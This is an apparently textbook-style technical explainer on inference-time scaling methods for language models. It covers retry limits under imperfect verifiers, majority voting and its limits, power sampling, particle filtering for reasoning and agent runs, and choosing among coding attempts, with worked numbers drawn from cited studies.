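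If $f$ is above zero, false negatives also lower the share of accepted answers that are correct. With $p=0.1$ and $f=0.05$, lowering $t$ from 1 to 0.5 reduces this share from 69% to 53%. At $t=0.05$, the verifier accepts right and wrong outputs at the same rate, so the share is 10%, the same as when picking a run at random. On a task where $t=0$, every accepted answer is wrong.

Such tests are common even in carefully reviewed benchmarks. SWE-bench gives a model a real software issue and accepts its edit if the tests that failed before the official fix now pass and those that passed before it still do. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, the tests were often too specific or even unrelated to the issue, so they could reject correct solutions. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a reviewed subset of 500 tasks, partly to solve this problem.

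In 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, choosing ones that models often failed. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that at least 59.4% of these had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. Because of how the tasks were chosen, that rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but at least 16% of all 500 tasks had such tests. If those tests rejected every correct solution, even a perfect model could not have scored above 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the report.

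A task whose tests reject correct outputs can look like a very hard one, because both produce a long series of rejections. More runs can help with a hard task, but they don't fix faulty tests. If the tests require a function name that the issue never mentions, a correct edit passes only when the model guesses the name, and hundreds more runs would produce a lucky guess rather than a better edit. Before raising the retry limit, a person should read a few of the rejected outputs and repair the tests if any of those outputs are correct.

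### Setting the retry limit

Let a correct answer be worth 1, an accepted error cost $c$, and no answer be worth 0. Let $p_k$ be the average chance of success on the tasks that still have no accepted answer before try $k$. That try gains $p_kt$ on average and loses $c(1-p_k)f$, so it is worthwhile if

$$p_k>\frac{cf}{t+cf}.$$

With $t=1$, $f=0.05$ and $c=4$, the threshold is 17%. In the mixed set of easy and hard tasks, $p_1$ is 45.5% and $p_2$ is 9.2%, so the program should stop after one try. With $c=1$, the threshold falls to 4.8%, which makes a second try worthwhile. But $p_3$ is only 1.9%, so the best limit is two tries. If runs are expensive, the expected gain from a try must also exceed the price of a run.

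As long as $t$ is greater than $f$, each round removes more easy tasks than hard ones and $p_k$ falls, so once a try is no longer worthwhile, no later one will be. A finite limit therefore makes sense when we don't know which tasks are hard. For a single task whose $p$ is known exactly, $p_k$ never changes, and if we ignore the computation used, the right limit is either zero or infinite.

If the values of $p$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the verifier accepts every correct output, the odds that an answer accepted on try $k$ is wrong are $kf$ to 1. At $f=0.05$, an answer accepted on the twentieth try is as likely to be wrong as right. Under the same assumptions, the best limit is $1/(cf)$, rounded down.

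Real tasks are often more polarised. A beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$ can describe a set in which most tasks are either very easy or very hard, and the odds are then $f(b+k-1)/a$ to 1. The parameter $a$ sets how quickly the failure rate falls with more tries. Meir and colleagues measured $a=0.34$ for Llama-3.1-8B on HumanEval. The next table gives the best limit for an even spread and for $a=b=0.34$. The average $p$ is 50% in both cases.

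| Wrong outputs that pass ($f$) | Error costs 1 | Error costs 4 | Error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 / 34 | 25 / 9 | 10 / 4 |
| 5% | 20 / 7 | 5 / 2 | 2 / 1 |
| 25% | 4 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |

Reducing $f$ from 5% to 1% with better tests raises the limit about fivefold. The user has to estimate $f$ from an audit and should put the upper end of its plausible range into the formula, because a low estimate from a small sample leads to far too many tries.

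The table assumes the same $f$ for every task, which was clearly false for the HumanEval tests. A user with a few hundred labelled tasks can avoid this assumption by using Stroebl and colleagues' procedure: store many runs per task, replay them in random orders, subtract $c$ for every accepted error, and choose the limit with the highest average. If that limit is 0, a person should do the tasks, or at least check every answer before anyone uses it.

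## Using agreement or the model's own probabilities instead of a scorer

Many tasks have no verifier, and some also have no reliable judge or reward model. A program can then compare the runs and return the most common answer, or it can favour outputs to which the model assigns high probability. Both methods assume that the outputs the model is most likely to produce are usually right.

### Majority voting

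In self-consistency, Wang and colleagues' form of voting, the program counts only the final answers of the N chains of reasoning and picks the most common one, even if it doesn't have more than half of the votes. The program must recognise when two answers are equivalent, such as 0.5 and 1/2, so voting suits numbers and multiple-choice options but not essays.

As N grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability under the model, so the vote converges to the model's most probable answer, even if that answer is wrong. For example, a single run might answer each of two questions correctly 40% of the time. Question A has two wrong answers, with probabilities of 45% and 15%, and question B has four, with 15% each. The table shows how often the vote is correct if the program breaks ties at random.

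| N | Question A | Question B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 41% | 55% | 48% |
| 25 | 39% | 89% | 64% |
| 100 | 29% | nearly 100% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 100% | 52% |
| Infinite | 0% | 100% | 50% |

On an equal mix of such questions, accuracy peaks at about 66% near N = 50, then falls to only 10 points above that of a single run. Voting settles question B within a few dozen runs. Question A takes far longer because its two leading answers are close, and until it settles, the correct one can still win by chance.

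Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, found such curves with GPT-3.5. On high-school physics questions, for example, voting accuracy first rose and then fell. They explain this by a mix of easy questions, where the correct answer is the most probable one, and hard questions, where it isn't. Suppose every question has two options, a share $\alpha$ of the questions are easy with a chance of success $p_1$, and the rest are hard with $p_2$. Their estimate of the best number of runs is

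$$N^*=2\,\frac{\ln\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{2p_1-1}{1-2p_2}\right)}{\ln\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}}.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, $p_1=0.85$ and $p_2=0.4$, the formula gives 4.0. The exact accuracy is 62.5% for one run, 64.6% for three and almost the same for five, and it approaches 50% as the number of runs grows. The theorem accompanying the formula predicts a steady rise in this example, so it has an inequality reversed.

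GPT-3.5 is obsolete, but the mechanism applies to any model. A recent textbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), nevertheless states that accuracy improves monotonically with N. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that for small models, voting lowers accuracy on most problems in a set of hard science questions. Average accuracy can still rise, because voting can lower accuracy by at most 5 points on a problem the model gets right 5% of the time, but can raise it by 40 points on one it gets right 60% of the time.

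### Condorcet's jury theorem

People often justify voting with Condorcet's jury theorem. If N voters independently choose between two options, and each is right with probability $p>\tfrac12$, then the majority is wrong with a probability of at most

$$e^{-2N(p-1/2)^2}.$$

The theorem doesn't help with question A, where $p$ is 40%. Separate runs on one question are independent, but with only two options and $p$ below one half, the probability that the majority is wrong approaches 1 as the number of runs grows. The correct answer can win with less than half of the votes, as in question B, but only if the wrong votes are spread across several answers.

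Putting a benchmark average into the theorem is also a mistake. A model that always gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right and always gets the other 30% wrong has an average of 70%, and voting leaves it there. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, prove that on two-option questions, unlimited voting changes accuracy by at most

$$2\bar p(1-\bar p)(1-\rho),\qquad \rho=\frac{\text{Var}(p)}{\bar p(1-\bar p)},$$

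where $\bar p$ is the average of $p$ over the questions. The correlation $\rho$ is 0 if all questions are equally hard and 1 if the model is always right or always wrong on each. With $\bar p=0.7$ and $\rho=0.9$, the limit is about 4 points.

One experiment used 13 open models of 3 to 20 billion parameters, with up to 30 runs per question. On grade-school mathematics, the share of problems with at least one correct run rose from 34.3% to 54.4%, but voting over direct answers captured almost none of this increase. A calculation that treated runs as independent predicted voting accuracy to within half a percentage point on average. The models were told to give the answer before the explanation, which removes most of the variety that Wang and colleagues obtained from separate chains of reasoning. The results are therefore weak evidence about voting among reasoning models.

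### Power sampling

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, use the model's probabilities directly. Their target distribution raises the base model's probability of each complete output to a power:

$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\alpha}.$$

This is a tilted distribution with $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\alpha-1}$ as the weight. The paper uses $\alpha=4$, so an output twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. If each answer in the two questions above is a single output, the correct answer's share falls from 40% to 38% on question A and rises to 93% on question B. Like voting, power sampling favours the most probable answer, but with a finite power it can still return a different one.

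Real answers can be worded in many ways. Voting adds up all the texts that end in the same answer, while power sampling compares individual texts, so the two methods can favor different answers. Suppose the wrong answer with 45% probability on question A is spread over nine texts of 5% each, and every other answer is a single text. Power sampling then gives the correct answer 98% of the time. If instead the correct answer is spread over eight texts of 5% each and every wrong answer is a single text, power sampling gives the correct answer 0.1% of the time.

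Power sampling also differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each next-token choice without regard to what follows. Suppose one opening has a probability of 40% and a single continuation, and another has a probability of 60% and two equally likely continuations. Sampling at a temperature of 1/4 produces the first opening 16% of the time. Power sampling with an exponent of 4 produces it 61% of the time, because that opening leads to the most probable complete text.

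Nobody can sample from this target directly, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The program writes in blocks of 192 tokens and, after each block, makes ten attempts to revise the text so far. In each attempt, it picks a random position, has the model rewrite everything from there to the end of the block, and accepts or rejects the rewrite. The chance of acceptance depends on how probable each version is under the target and how likely the model is to propose it. On mathematics problems, the method generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as an ordinary run.

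The table gives accuracy in percent on MATH500, HumanEval and GPQA (198 difficult science questions). The last column shows the same models' accuracy after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 / 32.9 / 27.8 | 69.0 / 51.2 / 35.3 | 74.8 / 57.3 / 38.9 | 78.5 / 53.7 / 39.9 |
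| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 / 32.9 / 27.8 | 62.8 / 52.4 / 30.3 | 70.6 / 62.2 / 31.8 | 74.0 / 56.1 / 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0 / 21.3 / 27.3 | 47.8 / 58.5 / 29.3 | 50.8 / 73.2 / 36.4 | 40.6 / 13.4 / 35.9 |

Power sampling beats low temperature in all nine comparisons, but low temperature alone gives most of the improvement in eight of them and requires no extra computation. Lowering the temperature accounts for 19 of the 25 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gains on MATH500 with power sampling. Power sampling's largest lead over reinforcement learning, 59.8 points for Phi-3.5-mini on HumanEval, is partly due to the training having made that model worse at coding. Every method in the table returns a single run, so the table doesn't compare power sampling with a vote over nine ordinary runs, which would use about as many tokens.

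The gains are smaller on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports a test of power sampling with Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME problems. On the 2025 set, power sampling solved 13.8%, compared with 13.3% for always taking the most probable token and 9.6% for ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6. On the 2022–2024 sets, power sampling and ordinary sampling both solved 10.0%, while always taking the most probable token solved 11.1%. The share of outputs without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a method that rewards probability can favour it.

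A particle filter can sample from the same target. If the base model writes the steps, each particle's weight is the cube of its latest step's probability. The filter in *Power-SMC* (2026) was 7 to 40 times faster than the Metropolis–Hastings version and did at least as well in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

### Intrinsic particle filtering

Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, replace the process reward model in a particle filter with the model's uncertainty about its next token. They measure this by the entropy

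$$\mathbb H=-\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v),$$

which is low when one token has nearly all the probability. The filter favours particles with low recent entropy. Before it computes the weights, it subtracts the population's mean entropy from each particle's entropy, divides by the standard deviation and applies a softmax. The printed formula for this step lacks a minus sign and, taken literally, would favour the least certain particles.

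The standardisation prevents one particle from taking all the weight, but it also discards the size of the differences in entropy. Four particles with entropies of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 get 61%, 25%, 10% and 4% of the weight, and so do four with entropies of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. The filter therefore selects just as strongly when the differences are noise. The weights are heuristic, as Giannone and colleagues acknowledge, so the convergence theorems for a known target offer little reassurance here.

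The test of the filter covered the hardest quarter of the problems in AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026, which is only seven or eight problems a year. It used 16 particles, steps of 128 tokens and ten repetitions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| AIME year | Single run, independent | Single run, filtered | Vote, independent | Vote, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 17.0 | 22.8 | 21.4 | 28.6 |
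| 2025 | 4.9 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| 2026 | 5.6 | 14.7 | 3.6 | 17.9 |

The average gain for a single run was 6.1 points. Results varied widely between repetitions, from 4.9% to 26.3% for the filter on AIME 2026. Votes after filtering can also mislead, because particles with a shared ancestor may agree only because the filter copied one line of reasoning many times.

A simpler method in the same paper generates ordinary runs and returns the one with the lowest typical entropy near its end. Over seven benchmarks, this method was right 44.1% of the time on average, compared with 46.0% for a vote and 38.8% for a single run. The vote beat it by 5 to 12 points on the three AIME sets. It beat the vote by 3 to 5 points on the other four, which included a coding benchmark where voting did slightly worse than a single run. On 100 difficult health questions, choosing the run with the lowest entropy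 lowered the score by 1.5%, while the particle filter raised it by 8.7%. The judge came from the same model family as the generator, so it may share some of the generator's errors.

Another test gives less reason to trust such signals. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tried 280 combinations of weighting method, dataset and model, and none beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of comparisons. Weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. In one model, whose weights were unchanged, a higher log-probability for an answer predicted that it was correct with reasoning switched off and wrong with reasoning switched on. Users should therefore check the direction of any confidence signal on labelled tasks, and check it again after changing the reasoning setting.

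### Different temperatures, prompts and models

If runs come from several sources, the vote converges to the most probable answer in their averaged distribution. Adding a second source helps on question A only if it shifts enough probability from the 45% answer to the correct one.

A different temperature rarely does this. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 models accept or reject claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to trick questions. Three runs of one model at a temperature of 0.7 had a median correlation of 1.00, where 0 means independence. The correlation measures whether runs fail on the same questions, so it can be high even though runs on a single question are independent.

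There is less evidence about prompts. According to Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), an earlier study by Wu and colleagues found that changing the prompt or the temperature did not fix the lack of variety in code from a single model. A new prompt is more likely to help if it supplies a missing fact or calls for a different method than if it only rewords the question.

Different models are less alike. In Li and Hai's tests, models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. For identical voters with accuracy $p$ and correlation $\rho$, the majority's error approaches

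$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt\rho}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $p=0.8$ and $\rho=0.6$, an infinite committee is wrong 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one model and 0% for independent voters.

Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on questions with three wrong options, where random choice would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong. Errors in the answer keys may inflate these figures, because models that agree on the correct answer are then all marked wrong. This could also explain part of the higher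 agreement among accurate models. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that implausible reference values inflated the correlation between models in their estimation task.

A group of different models can also do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 84.3% accuracy for a vote among 15 models and 90.5% for the best model alone. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Fortuna and Bertalanič also found that mixed teams didn't beat their strongest member on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) tested three reasoning models on competition mathematics and found that answers from another model can improve a weaker model's vote, but its comparisons don't show an advantage over using the more accurate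 model alone.

It is also unclear how to choose models whose errors differ. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture share more errors, and *Hidden Clones* (2026), a paper on models that process images, proposes giving each model family a single vote. But Li and Hai found no clear effect of model family after adjusting for ability and subject. Measuring how much the models' errors overlap on labelled tasks is safer than relying on company names.

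Mixing models helps more with numerical estimates, where the program averages the answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked for rough estimates of quantities that span many orders of magnitude. About 87% of a model's squared error came from a bias that all its runs on a question shared. Averaging the runs can remove only the other 13%, which lowers the typical error by 6 or 7%. With 30 runs, the share of estimates within a factor of ten of the reference rose only from 31.6% to 33.4%. A team of five models from different families did better than any of its members, but the gain is still limited. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) calculates that 30 estimates from one model are worth about 1.1 independent ones, and 30 from different models about 1.65.

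### Agreement as a reason to answer or abstain

A program can return an answer only if enough runs agree on it. This works well for errors such as arithmetic slips, which rarely lead different runs to the same wrong answer. It gives false confidence when the model has a misconception or misreads the question the same way in many runs. In the earlier example, the most common answer to question A is wrong and gets 45% of the votes, while the most common answer to question B is correct and gets 40%. Any cutoff low enough to accept the answer to B also accepts the answer to A.

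Agreement between two models can be useful evidence, but it can be much weaker than it looks. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, only 2% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong. If instead both are wrong on 12% of the questions and choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, 9% of the agreed answers are wrong. That is less than half of each model's 20% error rate, but more than four times the rate with independent errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) makes the same point about panels of judges.

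Even a unanimous answer can be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 ten-option questions that all 37 models in a test had answered incorrectly. On one, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others, 36 did. Reasoning can make the problem worse. When Althoubi switched it on, two wrong answers from the same model became more likely to match in all ten comparisons across datasets and model sizes.

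Low agreement signals a wrong answer more reliably than high agreement signals a right one, but it is imprecise. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) reports votes over five runs of two small models. In 80–90% of the cases where voting did harm, the winning answer had at most two votes. But the winner had that few votes on 72% of all questions for one model and 47% for the other, and compressing the models to four-bit precision raised these shares to 84% and 62%. Refusing to answer all such questions would therefore also discard many correct answers. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* tested whether agreement or entropy in a few runs could identify the questions on which voting would do harm, and neither prevented the harm.

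A cutoff for agreement needs the same calibration on labelled tasks as a cutoff for a judge's score, with the winning answer's share of the votes in place of the score. If even unanimous answers are wrong too often, adding more runs won't help, and the program needs an outside check.

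## Applying population methods to whole agent runs

At each step of an agent run, the model writes a command, a program executes it, and the result is added to the text the model continues from. A particle therefore includes the files the agent has edited, the processes it has started and anything it has changed on other computers, as well as the text.

### Copying an agent's surroundings

A partial solution to a mathematics problem can be copied as a string, but copying an agent that has edited a code repository and installed packages means copying the state of the computer it works on. Developers therefore run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that a program can save and restore. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a snapshot must capture the files and the memory of running processes together. If the program restores only the files, a running process may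 still have file contents in memory that no longer exist on disk.

In tests on software issues, the sandbox system E2B took 1.07 seconds to save a state and 0.42 seconds to restore one. Copying the files and repeating every earlier action took 14.2 seconds per restoration. In a search that branches often, saving and restoring states in these ways took up 39–51% of the total time. DeltaBox copies only what has changed since the last snapshot, which reduces this share to 1–2%.

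A sandbox snapshot doesn't cover anything outside the sandbox. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Restoring the sandbox removes the report but doesn't undo the changes to the database. For each supported remote operation, the paper's system records a compensating action, such as writing the old values back, and performs it when the agent returns to an earlier state. In system and database administration tasks, this added 1–3% to the completion time.

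Websites rarely offer snapshots. According to *WebOperator* (2025), earlier search programs reset the environment and replayed every action that led to the desired page. A replay can fail if the site responds differently the second time, so WebOperator first tries the replay in a parallel browser tab and checks the result.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Some actions cannot be undone. An agent can delete a calendar entry it created, but it cannot unsend an email that someone has read. If a filter drops the particle that sent the email, the message stays in the recipient's inbox. If the filter copies that particle, two runs continue as though each had sent it. When fifteen particles each place an order, the shop receives fifteen orders.

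Runs that share outside systems also interfere with each other. If one agent changes a customer's record, the other agents read the new value, and their runs are no longer independent samples for the same task. Each run therefore has to work on its own copy of the outside systems or stop before changing them.

### A workable procedure

1. Start each run in its own sandbox from the same snapshot. Replace outside services with test copies where possible, and allow only reading elsewhere.
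2. Let every agent work until it reaches a branch point, such as the end of a subtask or the moment before a costly action. Save the files, the processes and the transcript together.
3. Score the resulting state as well as the transcript. Run the tests, list the changed files and compare them with the agent's own account.
4. If the scores differ enough to justify resampling, copy whole snapshots in proportion to their weights, and record the ancestor of each copy.
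5. Choose one finished run. Check its proposed outside actions against the current state of the real systems, since these may have changed in the meantime, and then carry out the actions once.

This procedure doesn't fit an agent that needs a real reply from another person before it can continue. The program can instead choose one run at that point, send its message, and start a new population from the reply.

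Three complete runs cost three times as much as one, even before scoring, so agent experiments tend to use between 3 and 20 runs.

A program can instead compare proposed actions before the agent carries any of them out, which requires no copies of the sandbox. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, use a 4-billion-parameter model to score each proposed action. Only if the score is low does the program ask the agent for alternatives and choose the best. On the 500 software issues of SWE-bench Verified, this raised the share that MiniMax-M2.7 solved from 75.5% to 77.2%. The program compared alternatives at 3.4% of steps, and the cost rose by 9%. When MiniMax-M2.7 instead judged three of its own proposed actions at every step, it solved 75.3% at 3.35 times the cost of a single run.

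The 9% doesn't include running the small model. Zou and colleagues chose the threshold for a low score using 202 of the same 500 tasks. They did not retune it for a second agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had a similar gain, from 72.6% to 74.3%. Results varied by about a percentage point between repetitions, so part of either gain may be chance.

### Agentic Monte Carlo

Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, apply a particle filter to agents whose weights are not public. Their target gives each complete trajectory $\tau$, with total reward $r(\tau)$, the probability

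$$\pi_*(\tau)\propto\pi(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where $\pi$ is the unmodified agent. They treat $\pi$ as a Bayesian prior and the exponential as a likelihood, which makes $\pi_*$ a posterior over trajectories. Reinforcement learning has the same optimum if it maximises reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the original agent. The filter therefore tries to sample from the behaviour that such training aims for, without changing the model.

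For unfinished runs, a soft value function takes the place of a process reward model:

$$V(s_t)=\log\mathbb E\left[e^{(r(s_t)+\dots+r(s_T))/\beta}\right],$$

where the average is over the ways in which the agent might continue from state $s_t$. At each step, the program multiplies the run's weight by

$$e^{V(s_t)-V(s_{t-1})+r(s_{t-1})/\beta}.$$

Subtracting the previous value prevents the double counting described earlier. The last term adds back the reward from the previous state, which $V(s_t)$ no longer includes. Because the agent generates every particle, the program only has to request actions through an ordinary interface and does not need the model's log-probabilities.

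Nobody can compute $V$ exactly, so Hwang and colleagues train a language model of 3 to 11 billion parameters to estimate it. They record runs of the agent on training tasks and teach the model to predict the reward still to come from each state. For each task they make three runs, or eight in one environment, and keep only the best. This makes the predictions optimistic, because if a single run succeeds 30% of the time, the best of three succeeds 66% of the time.

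Hwang and colleagues use mild weights: they list $\beta=1$ in their settings, so a run certain to earn a reward of 1 has only 2.7 times the weight of one certain to earn nothing. They also resample only once or twice per run, at steps they chose by trying several schedules. On two of the environments, with five runs, resampling at these fixed steps gave better results than resampling whenever the effective sample size fell below a threshold.

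The main tests used three environments from the AgentGym benchmark. In WebShop, the agent looks for a product that matches a description, and the reward depends on how many attributes match. SciWorld simulates school science experiments and rewards each completed stage. In TextCraft, the agent must make an item that requires several crafting steps, and it gets a reward of 1 only if it succeeds. The table shows average rewards. All agents used ReAct, a prompting method in which the model writes a thought before each action.

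| Environment and agent | Single run | Best-of-15 | Agentic Monte Carlo, 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-11B | 0.159 | 0.562 | 0.625 |
| WebShop, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.113 | 0.403 | 0.488 |
| WebShop, GPT-5.1 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| SciWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.013 | 0.311 | 0.347 |
| SciWorld, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.250 | 0.616 | 0.673 |
| SciWorld, GPT-5.1 | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-11B | 0.102 | 0.296 | 0.543 |
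| TextCraft, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.852 |
| TextCraft, GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

The filter scores best in eight of the nine rows, but in most of them making fifteen runs adds more than the filter does. Both methods choose the final run by the environment's true reward, so the TextCraft figures measure coverage. A user who has to choose without that reward would get less from either method.

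The filter worked better with a trained value function. On WebShop with the Llama agent, it scored 0.625 with trained values but 0.556, slightly below best-of-15, when it prompted an untrained model for them. A more elaborate prompt with examples raised the untrained model's score to 0.580.

Resampling hurts performance in the last row of the table. Hwang and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.1's short, confident runs on TextCraft gave the value function too little variety to learn from, so the filter dropped some good runs. Even perfect values don't prevent such losses. If one of two runs is certain to succeed and the other is certain to fail, best-of-2 always succeeds, but two independent draws with $\beta=1$ lose the good run 7% of the time. Hwang and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that resampling with perfect values doesn't lower the population's average reward, but they note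 that it can lower the maximum, which is what best-of-N returns.

They also compared the filter with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the agent's weights. They trained their own GRPO agents on SciWorld after fixing a leak they found in the published code, which affected 30% of the test tasks.

| Agent and method | Score | Training cost | Cost of running the test |
|---|---|---|---|
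| Qwen-2.5-3B with GRPO, single run | 0.182 | $395 | $5 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B with GRPO, best-of-20 | 0.187 | $395 | $50 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, Agentic Monte Carlo, 5 runs | 0.133 | $148 | $47 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, Agentic Monte Carlo, 20 runs | 0.216 | $148 | $211 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B with GRPO, single run | 0.183 | $703 | $11 |
| GPT-5.1, Agentic Monte Carlo, 5 runs | 0.518 | $138 | $58 |

With the same small agent, the filter needs more than five runs to beat GRPO. At twenty runs it scores higher and costs less in total for one pass through the test. But each further pass costs 40 times as much as a pass with a single run of the GRPO-trained agent, so GRPO is cheaper in total from the second pass on. The GPT-5.1 result shows that the filter is useful for models that users cannot train, but it is weak evidence about how the two methods compare, because the agents differ so much.

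### Programs as particles

Particles are simple to copy when each is a complete program, and scoring is more reliable when a computer can run the program and measure the result. *SMCEvolve* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) uses such programs to search for better algorithms, equations and geometric arrangements. Its target distribution gives a program $x$ a probability proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{\beta R(x)}$, where $p_0$ is the model's own distribution and $R(x)$ is the measured score.

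The procedure starts with N complete programs and $\beta_0=0$, then raises $\beta_t$ in rounds until it reaches the final $\beta$. In each round, every program gets the weight

$$e^{(\beta_t-\beta_{t-1})R(x)},$$

and the procedure resamples. The language model then proposes K successive edits to each surviving copy. The procedure always accepts an edit that raises the score, and accepts one that lowers the score by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\beta_t\Delta}$. At $\beta_t=10$, for example, an edit that lowers the score by 0.1 has a 37% chance. Early rounds therefore tolerate worse programs, and late rounds mostly reject them.

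Each round raises $\beta_t$ as far as possible while keeping the effective sample size above a chosen share of N, and the search stops after the round that reaches the final $\beta$. Jiang and colleagues present this as automatic control of convergence, but it can also stop a search that is stuck. If all programs have the same score, their weights are equal however much $\beta_t$ increases, so the procedure jumps to the final value, completes one more round of edits and stops, even if every program is mediocre.

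Their theorem puts an upper limit on the number of model calls needed to approximate the target's averages. It assumes that the edits leave each round's target distribution unchanged and eventually reach that distribution from any starting program. An exact acceptance rule, like the one in power sampling, needs proposal probabilities that commercial interfaces don't provide. The implementation omits these probabilities, so the theorem describes an idealised version of the method. The theorem is also about population averages, whereas the experiments report the best program found.

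Those experiments compared SMCEvolve with three other evolutionary systems that used the same language models. SMCEvolve had the best score on 29 of 34 tasks in mathematics, algorithm speed and equation fitting, and it made fewer model calls than the others' fixed budgets allowed. But it could lose by a wide margin. On the task of finding polynomial roots, it made the program 2.4 times as fast, while the rival ShinkaEvolve made it 34 times as fast.

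Each figure is the best of three attempts, so the comparison doesn't show what a user should expect from a single attempt. The method also seems sensitive to its settings. On a circle-packing task, eight programs with two edits each per round reached 0.9993, while sixteen programs with one edit each and four programs with four edits each both reached only 0.9379. Two versions with a restricted choice of edits also ended at 0.9379, which suggests that many searches get stuck at the same arrangement.

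### Choosing among finished coding attempts

For most software tasks, users have no complete measure of success when they choose a run. Several studies measured how much of the available improvement a scorer can capture. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, have a separate agent explore the code and write a checklist for the task. A judge then marks each item as met or unmet for every attempt. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, have a judge read the records of two attempts at a time and score both. Zou and colleagues also tested this method, using the agent's own model as the judge.

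The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. "Best available" is the coverage, measured with the benchmark's tests. The last column is the gain from choosing a run divided by the gain from a perfect choice.

| Study | Benchmark and agent | Runs | Single run | Chosen run | Best available | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghavendra and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-32B | 16 | 22.6 | 40.6 | 51.4 | 63% |
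| Raghavendra and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 16 | 39.6 | 54.2 | 65.6 | 56% |
| Kwok and colleagues | Terminal-Bench V2, GPT-5.5 | 5 | 83.1 | 86.5 | 92.1 | 38% |
| Kwok and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, three different models | 3 | 76.1 | 78.2 | 84.4 | 25% |
| Zou and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 72.6 | 74.3 | 80.6 | 21% |
| Zou and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 | 75.5 | 75.9 | 82.2 | 6% |

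The largest gains came where the scorer was much stronger than the agent. Raghavendra and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the checklists and GPT-5 grade the attempts of much weaker models. The smallest gains came where the agent's model judged its own work, at 3.5 to 4.2 times the cost of a single run. The studies also differ in benchmark, number of runs and difficulty, so the table cannot isolate the effect of the judge.

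In the row with three different models, the single-run figure is their average. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 76.8% alone, so choosing among all three added only 1.4 points, or seven tasks. OpenAI's audit found that some of the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions, so the best-available column also contains errors.

On the Qwen3-32B attempts, Raghavendra and colleagues compared their checklists with other scorers. Choosing edits by running tests that the stronger model had written solved 33.6%, about the same as the 33.2% solved by choosing the edit most similar to the others. A judge given only the task and the edit reached 37.1%, and the checklists reached 40.6%. Running tests is therefore no advantage if they don't separate good attempts from bad ones.

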